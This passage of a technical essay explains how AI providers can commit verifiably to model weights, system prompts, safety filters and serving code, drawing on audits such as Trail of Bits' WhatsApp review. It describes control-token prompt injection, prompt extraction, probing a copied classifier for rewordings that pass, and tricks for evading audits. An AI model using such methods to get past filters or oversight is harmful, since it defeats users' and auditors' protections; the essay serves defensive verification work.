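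The stable tables include the tokenizer, the computation graph and a description of each layer. Song writes them into extra rows of the weight matrix, so C_W covers them too and they need no separate commitment. A prompt edit replaces only C_cfg. The published proof also shows that the keys in each table are strictly increasing, so no key occurs twice. Otherwise a provider could commit to a table with two entries for the same layer and choose between them later.

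LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, developed with researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, is a protocol for models with public weights. The checker downloads the model, computes a Merkle root over its weights and extracts the settings needed to repeat the computation. With each response, the provider returns a receipt that binds a deployment manifest, the prompt, the sampling randomness, the number of tokens and a record of the computation. If the checker later challenges the response, the provider has to open parts of that record, which exposes a wrong configuration or decoding policy.

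Unlike in Song's design, the checker doesn't have to trust the provider about which weights the root covers. This works only because the weights are public. The provider still supplies the manifest, and a receipt can show only that a response belongs to some manifest, so someone has to compare that manifest with the one an evaluator tested.

### Encoding without ambiguity

Both designs assume that a configuration can be turned into bytes in exactly one way. If the same configuration can produce different bytes, an honest provider will sometimes appear to have changed something. Different configurations must also produce different bytes, or a dishonest provider can swap one for another without being detected.

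JSON, the text format most services use for settings and requests, fails the first requirement. One program might write the temperature before top-p and another after it, or write 0.80 instead of 0.8, and the digests would differ although the settings are the same. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a scheme for signing the requests and responses of language-model services, solves this with a canonical form of JSON that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. It also forbids duplicate field names within an object. If a settings file gives the temperature first as 0 and then as 1, some programs will use the first value and others the last, so an auditor and a server could read the same committed file differently.

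Failures of the second kind often come from joining fields without marking where each one ends. The fields "ab" and "c" then produce the same bytes as "a" and "bc". In a chatbot, someone could move a sentence from the user's message into the system prompt without changing the digest. To prevent this, Song's encoding of a request puts a type and a length before each field. The first pair then begins with a text of length 2 and the second with a text of length 1. The type also distinguishes the number 1 from the character "1".

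A commitment has to distinguish an absent field from an empty one. A service might insert its default system prompt when a request omits the system prompt field but use no system prompt when the field contains an empty string. Song therefore distinguishes four cases: absent, null, an empty string and an empty list. In Guan's AEX, the customer chooses which request fields to bind, and the commitment lists any of those that were absent. If the customer binds the "tools" field but omits it from the request, and a gateway then adds a tool, the request no longer matches the commitment. The list protects only the request that the customer sent, and Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts further inside the service.

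Standardizing text too much can erase differences that affect tokenization. Unicode, the standard system for encoding characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on a screen, but a tokenizer may split them differently. Song therefore keeps the exact Unicode, and binds an image by its bytes and the version of the preprocessing code, since two versions could resize the same file differently.

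The last part of the encoding is the conversion to tokens. Chat models use control tokens, which mark where a system prompt or a user's turn begins. If a user types the text that represents the start of a system message, a tokenizer that doesn't guard against this will turn it into the real control token, and the model will treat what follows as an instruction from the provider. The user would in effect have written part of the system prompt, even though the provider's prompt and template would both match their digests.

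Song requires splitting the input into typed segments, such as control markers, ordinary text and tool results, and tokenizing each one separately. Only control segments can produce control tokens. Tokenizers merge neighboring fragments into longer tokens, but Song forbids merges across segment boundaries. Otherwise, the end of a committed prompt could merge with the start of the user's message, and the same prompt would become different tokens in different requests. The proof has to derive the tokens from the text by these rules, so the provider cannot supply its own tokens.

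### A digest that left out the file names

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI models on users' messages inside trusted execution environments. Its prompts and model weights are secret, but Meta publishes their digests, and outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can examine the files. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), found a flaw in how Meta computed those digests (finding 19 of 28).

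For each directory of secret files, Meta's software hashed the content of every file, sorted the digests alphabetically by file name, and hashed that sequence. The names determined the order but did not go into the hash. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts.

| Directory | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| As reviewed | summarize_long_conversations.json, with the long prompt | summarize_short_conversations.json, with the short prompt |
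| Rearranged | ignored.json, with the long prompt | summarize_long_conversations.json, with the short prompt |

The two directories hold the same contents in the same order, so they have the same digest. In the rearranged one, however, long conversations get the prompt written for short ones.

The review also describes a more serious attack. An engineer includes a malicious file that the software doesn't appear to use, and the reviewers pay it little attention. Later the engineer renames the files, keeping their order, so that the software loads the malicious one as a model.

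Hess and colleagues rated the flaw's severity as low. Renaming cannot introduce new content, and Meta had separately stopped loading models from a file format that can carry executable code. Their executive summary lists the flaw as resolved, but the detailed results list it as unresolved. Meta replied that its secret files contain no unmeasured code and cannot cause any to run, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder.

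That may be a reasonable answer for protecting users' messages, which was the purpose of the review. It does not help with the two prompts, which involve no running code. An evaluator could use the digest to verify the contents of the prompts, but not which instructions the model received.

The review recommends two repairs. The simpler one is to pack each directory into an archive that preserves file names and hash the archive. The more thorough one adds a label stating what the files are for, which the software checks before loading them. The toy manifest already has such labels. For example, L6 is the hash of a string that begins with "system prompt".

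The next finding shows that a label helps only if someone checks it. Meta sorted its digests into separate logs for different kinds of software, but the programs that verified the digests did not check which log each one came from. The program that coordinates requests could therefore send a request meant for the machine that screens outputs to a machine that writes summaries, and accept that machine as genuine. Meta then restricted the programs to a set of trusted logs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a stricter rule, under which each service's policy specifies which log its digests must come from.

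### What the manifest does not list

Even a perfectly encoded manifest binds only what it lists. Software takes in settings from many places, and people who write manifests can easily overlook some of them.

Default settings are the easiest to miss because nobody writes them down. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running open models, has an option for the number format of the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. According to Debian's manual for the program, the default is 16-bit, but the operator can choose formats as small as 4-bit. A manifest copied from the operator's settings file would omit this option if the operator had never set it, and a later version of the program could change the default unnoticed. Song's catalog of cheats also includes shrinking this cache. The provider should therefore record the values the software uses after filling in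 the defaults. Guan applies the same idea to requests, where a service can make one commitment to the request as the customer sent it and another to the request as executed, encoding both in the same way.

Ten on/off feature flags allow 1,024 configurations, and an evaluator has probably tested only a few. If the manifest lists the code but not the flags, the same root covers all 1,024. The manifest should list each flag, its permitted values and the rule that decides which customers get which value.

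Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The llama.cpp manual lists one that changes the cache format, and others can replace code. In Private Processing, the protected machine read some variables from an unmeasured disk image. Hess and colleagues showed that an insider could use a variable called LD_PRELOAD to load a malicious program with full privileges without invalidating the machine's attestation. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

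Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws the general lesson that a protected machine should either measure a piece of data or treat it as hostile. Similarly, the provider can either list an input in the manifest or have the software reject it unless it is known to be harmless.

Remote settings are values that a service fetches while it is running. A service can commit to them even though they change without a new release, as long as its software verifies each new value before using it. Meta publishes separate digests for its system prompts, the thresholds of its integrity checks and a list of trending topics, and the machines load such files only after checking them.

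The safest policy is to refuse any input that the manifest does not list. LambdaClass adopts a version of this policy in CommitLLM, where verification fails if a response depends on a feature that the checker doesn't support. The system must actually enforce the refusal, though. Another WhatsApp finding was that the check on secret files could fail silently, so Meta changed the startup sequence so that the main service starts only if the check succeeds.

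However, refusing unknown inputs can cause outages. A harmless new option can stop the service until someone updates the manifest, and operators may need to turn something off quickly in an emergency. The provider can reduce this problem by listing its emergency switches and their possible positions in advance and having the evaluator test each position. This works for a switch that disables web search, but not for a field that lets an operator add any text to the system prompt, because no evaluator can test every text.

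Even the more complete designs have limits. The first version of FlashProve-Next does not support sampling settings chosen by the customer. It also leaves out separate models such as external classifiers, and Song suggests giving these their own identifiers. Without such an identifier, the proof system still accepts an empty response if a public code indicates that a classifier blocked the request, so a provider could make the classifier much stricter without changing model_id.

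A bigger gap in the toy manifest is that it has no entry for the serving code, which reads the entries and is supposed to reject anything unlisted. A bank that published this manifest could change the code to ignore all eight entries without changing the root.

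## Keeping prompts and safety filters secret while committing to them

A manifest can list a system prompt by its digest without showing the text, and many providers would commit to their prompts only this way. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audits, because system prompts are proprietary. Breunig (2026) points out in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that successive versions of a prompt also reveal a company's product decisions. Providers hide safety filters because someone with a copy of a classifier can try thousands of rewordings against it in private and send the real service only the one that gets through.

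An auditor needs to know what the provider committed to, because a digest shows only that the text behind it hasn't changed. If nobody outside the company has examined that text, an unchanged prompt could still be harmful.

### Guessing the text behind a digest

Prompts are predictable enough that an attacker can work one out from an unsalted digest by guessing. Suppose a rival of the bank behind BankGPT has seen an old version of BankGPT's system prompt and believes that only three numbers have changed: the largest loan, the highest share of income that repayments may take, and a safety margin on interest rates. If each number has 100 plausible values, there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible prompts. At 1,000 characters each, they add up to one gigabyte of text, which an ordinary laptop can hash in seconds.

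Short secrets are even easier to guess. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, a guide to digital identity documents, gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses. A classifier's cutoff between 0 and 1, set to two decimal places, takes at most 101.

A random salt of 256 bits prevents this:

D = H(label, salt, prompt)

There are 2^256 possible salts, or about 10^77. At 10^21 hashes per second, trying one candidate wording with every salt would take about 10^56 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even a complete search would not identify the prompt, because a wrong wording would also match D under about one salt on average. The commitment is still binding, since the provider can't feasibly find those other matches either.

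Each secret component needs its own salt. If the bank used one salt for the whole manifest, opening the tokenizer's leaf to an auditor would reveal the salt that protects the prompt. The bank also needs a new salt whenever the prompt changes, as Song requires. If it reused the salt, returning to last month's prompt would produce last month's digest, and everyone would see that the bank had gone back to the old prompt.

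The provider also has to keep the salt for each commitment, because it can't open the commitment without it. In a dispute, a dishonest provider could claim to have lost the salt, so an auditor should ask the provider to deposit the text and the salt with a third party when it makes the commitment.

### What a salted digest still reveals

Digests all have the same length, but other parts of a service can reveal how long a hidden prompt is. If the provider bills for hidden input tokens, a customer can work out the length by subtracting the tokens they typed from the billed total. A proof whose size grows with the prompt would also reveal it. Song therefore pads hidden prompts to a fixed length and requires that secrets not affect a proof's size, when it arrives or whether it is produced. Padding doesn't help if the usage counts that the API normally returns include the hidden prompt, because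 observers can still see those counts.

The number of entries can also reveal information. A ninth leaf that appears in the bank's manifest shortly before a product launch suggests a new filter. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, faced this problem with identity documents whose holders can hide some of the fields, because the presence of a hidden membership number still shows that the holder is a member. The IETF recommends adding decoy digests in such cases. The bank could publish sixteen leaves from the start and fill the unused ones with random values.

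The timing of changes is harder to hide. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the prompt for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a long new rule against quoting lyrics. The rule appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Because the prompt came with a new model, outsiders would have learned little from a digest alone. They would have learned more from an unexplained prompt update between releases in the same week as the lawsuit.

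More detailed records reveal more. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), anyone can look up when the company submitted each digest. Because its prompts and integrity thresholds have separate digests, outsiders can tell which of the two changed.

A provider can hide when it makes changes by publishing a freshly salted digest every day, even when nothing has changed. However, customers would then get no warning of real changes, which was one of the main benefits of a public record. The provider could give auditors the true dates in confidence, although an emergency fix would still have to wait for the next scheduled digest or break the pattern.

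People can often extract hidden prompts from deployed models, as *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of 41 commercial models. The salt is still useful after such a leak, because without it anyone could use the hash to confirm that the leaked copy was exact.

### Publishing the text

The simplest option is to publish the prompt. Anyone can then hash it, compare the hash with the manifest and judge the wording.

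AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues for publishing prompts on political grounds. Editing the prompt is the easiest way for an insider to slant a chatbot's answers, as in the Grok episode about South Africa, and other people can notice the change if the prompt is public. The group also worries about subtler uses, such as steering sad users toward an advertiser's antidepressant. It concedes that a patient company could train the slant into the weights, so it also wants developers to publish their model specifications, which describe the values they train for.

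Published prompts have already been useful to outsiders. Willison keeps a public archive of Anthropic's prompts with automated summaries of each change. According to the summary for Fable 5.1, the new prompt no longer contains rules against thanking users for reaching out or inviting them to keep talking. An evaluator who had tested whether Claude encourages emotional dependence would want to know about this change.

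Few developers publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits only Anthropic and xAI with transparency about their system prompts, and reports none for frontier systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, March 2026) gives the same account of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A month later, Willison (2026) overlooked xAI's public repository in calling Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

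Even Anthropic publishes only part of the instructions its models receive. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, the output included rules missing from the published prompt and attributed them to blocks of text added for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. A commitment to the complete assembled prompt would make such gaps obvious, because the published text would not match the digest.

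When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted a line from the system prompt that Willison could not find in the history of xAI's public prompt repository. Willison criticized xAI's manual publishing process and suggested updating the repository automatically with each deployment. A stronger fix would be for the servers to refuse any system prompt whose digest is not in the public record.

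AI Futures Project relies on the law instead. It expects regulators, investors and journalists to punish a company that publishes a false prompt, and employees to report it. That may deter a deliberate lie, but it would do less about an outdated repository, which might be unintentional.

The group accepts some secrecy. If a document lists the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model can avoid them, the provider may black out the list, provided outside experts confirm that it contains nothing else. A Merkle tree suits this well. The provider makes each passage a separate leaf, publishes the harmless ones and opens the blacked-out one only to the experts, who can check that it is the passage the provider committed to. They should read it in context, since a short hidden passage could cancel everything before it.

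There is a stronger case for publishing prompts than filters. Rivals can often extract a prompt, so hiding it protects less than it appears to, and the public has a legitimate interest in much of how a prompt affects users. A classifier's weights and cutoff are harder to extract through queries, and publishing them would directly help attackers.

### Showing the text to reviewers

A provider that won't publish the text can give it and its salt to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers recompute the digest, compare it with the manifest, test the component and publish a report that names the digest. Everyone else learns that the reviewers examined exactly the committed text, but has to trust their competence and independence.

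Meta divides the components of its WhatsApp service into two classes. The first, auditable artifacts, consists of the program binaries, the lists of revoked components and the identities of authorized machines. Meta releases these to eligible researchers, who can inspect them and run them in conditions close to production. The second class, models and system prompts, is private apart from confidential reviews like the one by Trail of Bits. Meta states that this second class contains no code, binaries or executables.

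This division makes sense for a service whose main promise is that Meta cannot read users' messages, because code could send a message elsewhere, while a prompt is only text that a model reads. However, the private class is the important one for an audit of the service's answers.

Users get some assurance about the private files. The attestation that Meta's machines send to a user's phone includes evidence that the prompt they loaded is in the log. If a reviewer's report includes that prompt's digest, the machines loaded the same prompt the reviewer read.

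Reviews of this kind are slow and expensive. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a 115-person-day security and privacy assessment of WhatsApp's message summaries. Meta can't repeat that for every prompt edit. Meta also hired the firm, as companies usually do for security reviews, and readers may want to take that into account.

A regulator can be the reviewer instead. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including the system prompt in a report to the AI Office, which oversees such models for the EU. Chan argues that this commitment covers the prompts of all the developer's own products that use the model. The code offers no easy way to check whether a submitted prompt is the one in use. Chan suggests that the office ask the developer, look at prompts that third parties have extracted, and request documents on how the company prevents unauthorized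 changes. These checks rely on the developer's word or on unreliable copies. It would be better if the developer also submitted the salt, so that the office could compute the prompt's digest and compare it with those that production machines attest to.

### Testing the text inside protected hardware

With a trusted execution environment, an evaluator can test a secret prompt without reading it. Jin and colleagues describe the general procedure as

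r = f(x, s)

where f is a public program, x its public input, s a secret input and r the result. The attestation covers f together with a hash of x and r. In a safety audit, f would be the test program, x the test questions, s the provider's prompt and r the score. Anyone who trusts the hardware and has the code of f can then confirm that the published test really produced that score.

However, the attestation does not identify s, so a provider could run the test with a cautious prompt, deploy a different one, and still have a valid signature. To prevent this, f must hash the secret prompt with its salt and include the digest in r. The attestation then ties the score to a specific entry in the manifest.

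If the test questions are public, a provider can write a prompt that does well on them and badly on others. The evaluator can keep the questions secret too, by loading them into the same protected machine and publishing only a commitment to them. The program should then output only the score, since a full transcript could reveal both the questions and the prompt.

This arrangement requires trust in the hardware and the test rather than in the discretion of a confidential reviewer. It also detects only what the test covers. A person reading the bank's prompt might notice an instruction to favor the bank's own insurance, which a test for toxic language would miss.

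### Proving facts about hidden text

A zero-knowledge proof can connect a hidden prompt to a particular response. In FlashProve-Next, Song's design, every proof takes the whole padded prompt as a hidden input, recomputes C_cfg and model_id, and checks that the result equals the published identifier. The proof then uses the same hidden text to assemble the model's input. A checker learns that the committed prompt was used to compute this response, but not what the prompt was. For a small model, opening the hidden configuration takes up to 400,000 of a proof's roughly 1.5 billion data cells, so it adds little to the work of proving.

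This doesn't establish what instructions the prompt contains. In principle, a provider could also prove simple facts about the text, for example that it differs from the reviewed version only in the date. Reviewers then wouldn't have to reread the prompt after routine updates. A proof that a banned sentence is absent is less useful, since the provider could paraphrase the sentence.

A program cannot determine by comparing strings whether a prompt makes a model deceptive. The provider would have to run the model on a set of test questions and prove the results, which means proving many answers instead of one.

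### Whether a filter ran and whether it works

All four arrangements can bind a filter as well as a prompt, but a provider can bind itself to a bad filter. If the filter's cutoff is set so that it blocks nothing, the digest will still match and every proof that the filter ran will still be valid.

Jin and colleagues built a system for proving that a filter ran. The filter and a wrapper program are public, while the developer's agent, including its prompt, stays secret. The wrapper runs inside a trusted execution environment and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. The hardware then signs an attestation that covers the wrapper, the user's request and the response. In simulated attacks, the checks caught every altered filter, attestation and response. Using the trusted execution environment made responses and filter checks take 25% to 38% longer.

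The system has two weak points that an auditor should look for in any such design. First, the filter can depend on an outside service, as in the main test, where the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter's API. The attestation shows that the wrapper made the call, but not which model OpenRouter ran. Jin and colleagues leave the person checking to decide whether to trust outside services. Second, the secret agent could bypass the filter if it could run commands inside the protected machine. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts and other files that can't be executed, much as Meta keeps code out of its private class.

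The filter may be inaccurate even when everything works as intended. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A user could receive a valid proof with any unsafe answer the filter missed. Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can also search for harmful answers that it accepts. The researchers therefore warn against presenting a proof that a filter ran as a proof of safety.

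An auditor should keep three claims apart:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A filter ran on this response | An attestation or proof that covers the filter and the response | Nobody has tested the filter |
| It was the tested filter | The same digests for its weights, cutoff and stock replies in the evaluator's report | The test was too easy |
| The filter works | Results on questions the provider had not seen, including deliberate attacks | Attackers find a new method |

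Cryptography can verify the first two claims for anyone who trusts the hardware or the proof system. The third depends on testing, and a commitment can't make up for a poor test. Users of Jin and colleagues' system would rely on the research community to decide which public filters are good enough, whereas users of a secret filter have to rely on whoever was allowed to test it.

Secrecy can also make a filter look better than it is. If testers have no more access than an ordinary customer, a good result may only mean that they didn't have time to find the weaknesses. The evaluator should give some testers the classifier itself, under confidentiality, and report separately how often they get past it. That rate is a better guide to how well the filter would work if a copy leaked.

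## Showing that the running software was built from reviewed code

The commitments and checks described so far all depend on the serving code, which BankGPT's manifest left out. An evaluator can review the source code that programmers write, but servers run binaries, which a compiler generates from that source code. Two people can use a binary's digest to confirm that they have the same file, but they can't determine from the digest which source code the file came from.

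Attackers have exploited this gap. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software during build and distribution, cites the browser extension The Great Suspender as an example. An attacker published a version that did not come from its purported source code, so anyone who had reviewed that source had not reviewed the published version.

### The chain from source to running process

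A provider can link the reviewed source to the running program with a series of signed statements, each covering one step between the two. In the table, a revision is one saved version of the source code, and a container image is a package that holds a program and the files it needs.

| Link | What the statement asserts | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source revision | This revision went through the steps that the repository's owner requires, such as review | The system that stores the source code |
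| Build provenance | The binary with this digest came from this revision, through this build process | The build platform |
| Container image | This package is an official release | The provider or its release software |
| Machine startup | The machine started with this firmware, operating system and loader | The processor |
| Loader | The machine then loaded a container, model and prompt with these digests | The processor, which signs a digest of the loader's results |
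| Running process | No statement | Nobody |

An evaluator who has reviewed one revision of BankGPT's serving code would follow the chain backward from the running container. The bank's machine sends a hardware attestation that includes the container's digest. The evaluator finds the provenance for that digest and checks whether the source revision it lists is the one they reviewed. If any digest doesn't match the next statement, the chain doesn't show that the running software was built from the reviewed code.

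The last row is empty because hardware attestation covers what a machine loads, not what happens in its memory afterward. The evaluator has to use the loaded files to infer what the process is doing.

### Who vouches for the build

The open framework in-toto provides a common format for such statements. Each signed statement contains the digests of the files it describes, the type of claim and its details. According to SLSA, which uses this format for build provenance, in-toto also defines how to verify a whole workflow. For example, the bank could require a signed test result as well as provenance before its machines accept a new container.

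SLSA's Build track grades provenance by how hard it is to forge. Level 0 has no requirements. At Level 1 the provenance exists, which helps catch mistakes such as building from the wrong revision, but it may be unsigned. At Level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, so a checker can detect changes made after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps. These requirements are meant to prevent tampering during the build. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious behavior into every build.

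The Source Track, added in SLSA 1.2 in November 2025, covers how people write, review and manage source code. The repository's owner alone decides the expected process, so an evaluator has to check which controls an attestation lists before treating the revision as reviewed. SLSA's *Current activities* lists two more tracks that are still drafts. One would use hardware attestation to detect tampering with the machines that run builds. The other would record how a company checked each outside library before using it. For now, a program's SLSA level does not cover the libraries it depends on.

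A more basic difficulty in applying SLSA to an AI audit is that it protects honest producers and their customers from tampering but offers no remedy against a malicious producer of closed-source software. In an audit, the producer is the party under suspicion. A provider that runs its own build platform signs its own provenance, so a Level 3 claim depends on trusting the provider. To convince a skeptic, the provider needs a build platform that somebody else controls or a build that outsiders can repeat.

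### Signing models and listing components

Model weights and tokenizers aren't compiled from source code, so they need a different kind of evidence. A publisher can sign these files so that a recipient can verify who published them and that they haven't changed since they were signed.

Ordinary signing keys last for years and can be stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys by issuing a certificate that is tied to a person's or program's login identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where a company can spot models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

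Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in which one signature covers a list of files, which can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The list gives each file's path as well as its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so it avoids the flaw in Meta's digests that ignored file names. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the format. The signing library is less mature than this adoption suggests, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, from October 2025, was still labeled "alpha".

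A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of a product's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for the SBOMs of AI systems. The elements include a hash for every model and dataset, but only a suggestion to state the tokenizer's type. Input and output filters are listed as examples of security controls that the provider should describe, and system prompts have no element of their own. Anyone compiling an SBOM without access to a model file should enter "unknown" for its hash, so a company that calls a closed model through an API could say little about the model it uses.

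In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners added component hashes and the author's signature to the general elements for all software in their *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The document does not cover extra elements specific to AI.

### Five components compared

The table applies these standards to five parts of a serving stack. The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and runs the model, and GPU kernels are the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the graphics chip.

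| Component | What the standards handle well | What they only list or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Build provenance ties the binary to a source revision | Each library needs its own provenance |
| GPU kernels | Build provenance works for kernels compiled together with the engine | Kernels compiled later on the server, and vendors' closed libraries |
| Tokenizer file | Model signing covers the exact file | The G7 list gives only the type of tokenizer |
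| Prompt file | Model signing can cover it as an ordinary file | No dedicated entry in the G7 list, and no record of text added at runtime |
| Classifier | Hashes and signatures cover its weights | The cutoff, the stock replies and whether the filter is switched on |

GPU kernels are harder to link to reviewed code than the engine is, because many engines compile some of them on the server for the particular chip and model. These kernels don't exist when the build platform signs its provenance. A provider can compile them in advance and measure them like any other file. Meta does something like this in WhatsApp's Private Processing, where stored kernels have their own section in the public log. The digest then determines which kernels the machine loads, but it doesn't connect them to reviewed source code.

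The standards are weakest for the prompt, the component with the largest measured effect on behavior. They were developed in software security to guard against malicious code, which a prompt doesn't contain. A provider can still apply them to prompts by storing the prompts in the same repository as its code, under the same review rules, and signing each release. None of the standards requires this, so an evaluator should ask for it explicitly.

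### Builds that outsiders can repeat

A build is reproducible if anyone who runs it on the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Outsiders can then rebuild a program and compare its digest with the original's, without trusting whoever built the original.

It is rarely possible to check a serving stack by rebuilding it from source and comparing the results. Much of the code is private, so the public can't rebuild it. Binaries also contain incidental details, such as the build time, directory names and the order in which parallel jobs finished. Chip vendors supply some components only as binaries. Certain GPU compilers time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two runs can produce different results from the same source. Weights are even harder to reproduce, because repeating a large training run would be enormously expensive and rounding differences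 would probably still change the outcome.

In their Trail of Bits review of Private Processing, Hess and colleagues found that nobody outside Meta could rebuild the system's machine images from public sources (finding 18, rated high severity). The images combined public Linux packages with Meta's own compiled programs, and changing a single instruction in one of those programs could be enough to create a back door.

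Meta's internal records had gaps too. Someone had manually compiled the bootloader, the program that starts the machine, and the deployment software fetched it from internal storage. A single developer could alter such a binary without a second person's review or a lasting record. The public log would have recorded the bad image's digest, but Hess and colleagues concluded that malicious code added this way might never be discovered, even by Meta's own security engineers.

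Meta responded by automating its builds and verifying their provenance. Every binary in an image now either comes from version-controlled source code or appears in a version-controlled list of checksums. Meta also rebuilt its model-serving machines around vLLM, an open-source inference engine. Hess and colleagues rated the finding as partially resolved because outsiders still can't get full assurance about the images from reading the source code. In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that full reproducibility remained challenging.

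These changes mostly help Meta trust its own images. Outside researchers can inspect the binaries that Meta releases, but a small hidden change is much harder to find there than in source code. Hess and colleagues also recommended that no single person be able to publish an image's digest. One engineer would take responsibility for the change, and a security representative from another team would confirm that the digest came from the automated build. Other providers could adopt this rule long before their builds are reproducible.

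### What Meta's measurement missed

Even a perfect build record wouldn't cover what a program reads when it starts. This was the problem in finding 13, the environment-variable flaw, which Hess and colleagues also rated high severity.

The host, the ordinary computer on which the protected machine ran, supplied the variables on the same disk as the certificates and log proofs. The processor's measurement covered the firmware and operating system but not this disk. The machine could therefore have run an insider's code even if the source review, the build and the logged image were all in order.

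Meta fixed the flaw by strictly validating the variables rather than measuring them. It did the opposite for finding 17, a related flaw involving the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The processor's measurement now includes the expected digest of those tables, and the bootloader checks the actual tables against it. Strict validation makes sense for values that differ between machines, such as network addresses, but a setting that should be identical on every machine is better measured.

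### Changing a prompt without changing the machine image

The simplest way to avoid unmeasured files is to put everything in one image. However, every prompt edit would then require a new image, and the measurement that users' devices check would change each time. Meta's system instead measures the machine in stages:

1. The processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, its boot settings and a small startup file system.
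2. The startup file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. A package loader in the main file system receives the container, model and prompts from the host. It compares each package's digest with the expected value and with a proof that the digest is in the public log.
4. An attestation agent collects these proofs in a bundle, and the processor signs a report that covers the bundle's digest.

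In simplified form, the report is:

report = Sign(M, H(K), H(bundle))

M is the measurement from the first step, and K is a public key that the machine creates for the connection. The bundle also contains a random value from the user's device. If Meta edits a prompt, the bundle changes but M stays the same, so an evaluator who has already reviewed the machine image and container only has to review the new prompt.

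The machine loads its container once, at startup, and needs a reset to run another version, so no one can swap the container between the check and its use. The log proofs for packages arrive over a channel that closes before the first user request, so a new prompt probably also requires a restart, but not a new image.

This flexibility means relying more on software, because the hardware directly measures only the first step. A faulty loader could report a prompt that the machine isn't using, so the loader needs especially careful review. Users' devices also have to require a proof for every package, or a provider could leave one out. Meta's policies specify which packages each service's attestation must include.

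### Binding a weight file to a server

Tinfoil, a company that serves open models from protected machines, binds the weights more directly. Tinfoil (2026) describes its tool Modelwrap, which downloads one exact version of a model and packs it into a read-only disk image in a repeatable way. Modelwrap then splits the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them. The tree's root goes into the machine's boot settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the inference engine reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match.

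The attestation covers weights that the machine hasn't loaded yet, because it covers both the root hash and the code that checks blocks against it. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and four levels of hashing are enough to reach the root. The hashes add 32/4,096, or about 0.8%, to the size of the image, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements.

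Modelwrap checks the data on every read. Signing the files would be simpler, but a recipient usually verifies a signature once, and a malicious host could alter the disk afterward. In Tinfoil's own tests, checking every read made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer but had no effect on speed once the weights were in the GPU's memory.

Anyone can repeat the packaging for a public model and compare roots. Users of a private model can verify only that its weights haven't changed, unless an evaluator's report includes the root of the weights the evaluator tested. The checks also stop once the weights are read from disk. Some inference engines can convert weights to a lower precision while loading them, so the measurement must also include the engine and its launch settings.

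A new model changes the processor's measurement with Modelwrap, but not with Meta's package loader. Modelwrap's approach is reasonable for weights, because they seldom change and the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a loader's report. Meta's method is more practical for a prompt that changes every week.

### Origin and integrity, but not behavior

If every link holds, the evaluator knows where each component came from and that nobody altered it before the machine loaded it, but the component can still be faulty. One of the bugs behind the complaints about Claude in 2025 was in compiled code for choosing among likely tokens. A reviewer could have approved the source, and the build platform could have signed accurate provenance for the faulty program. Even a reproducible build wouldn't necessarily have exposed the bug, since everyone using the same compiler would have reproduced it.

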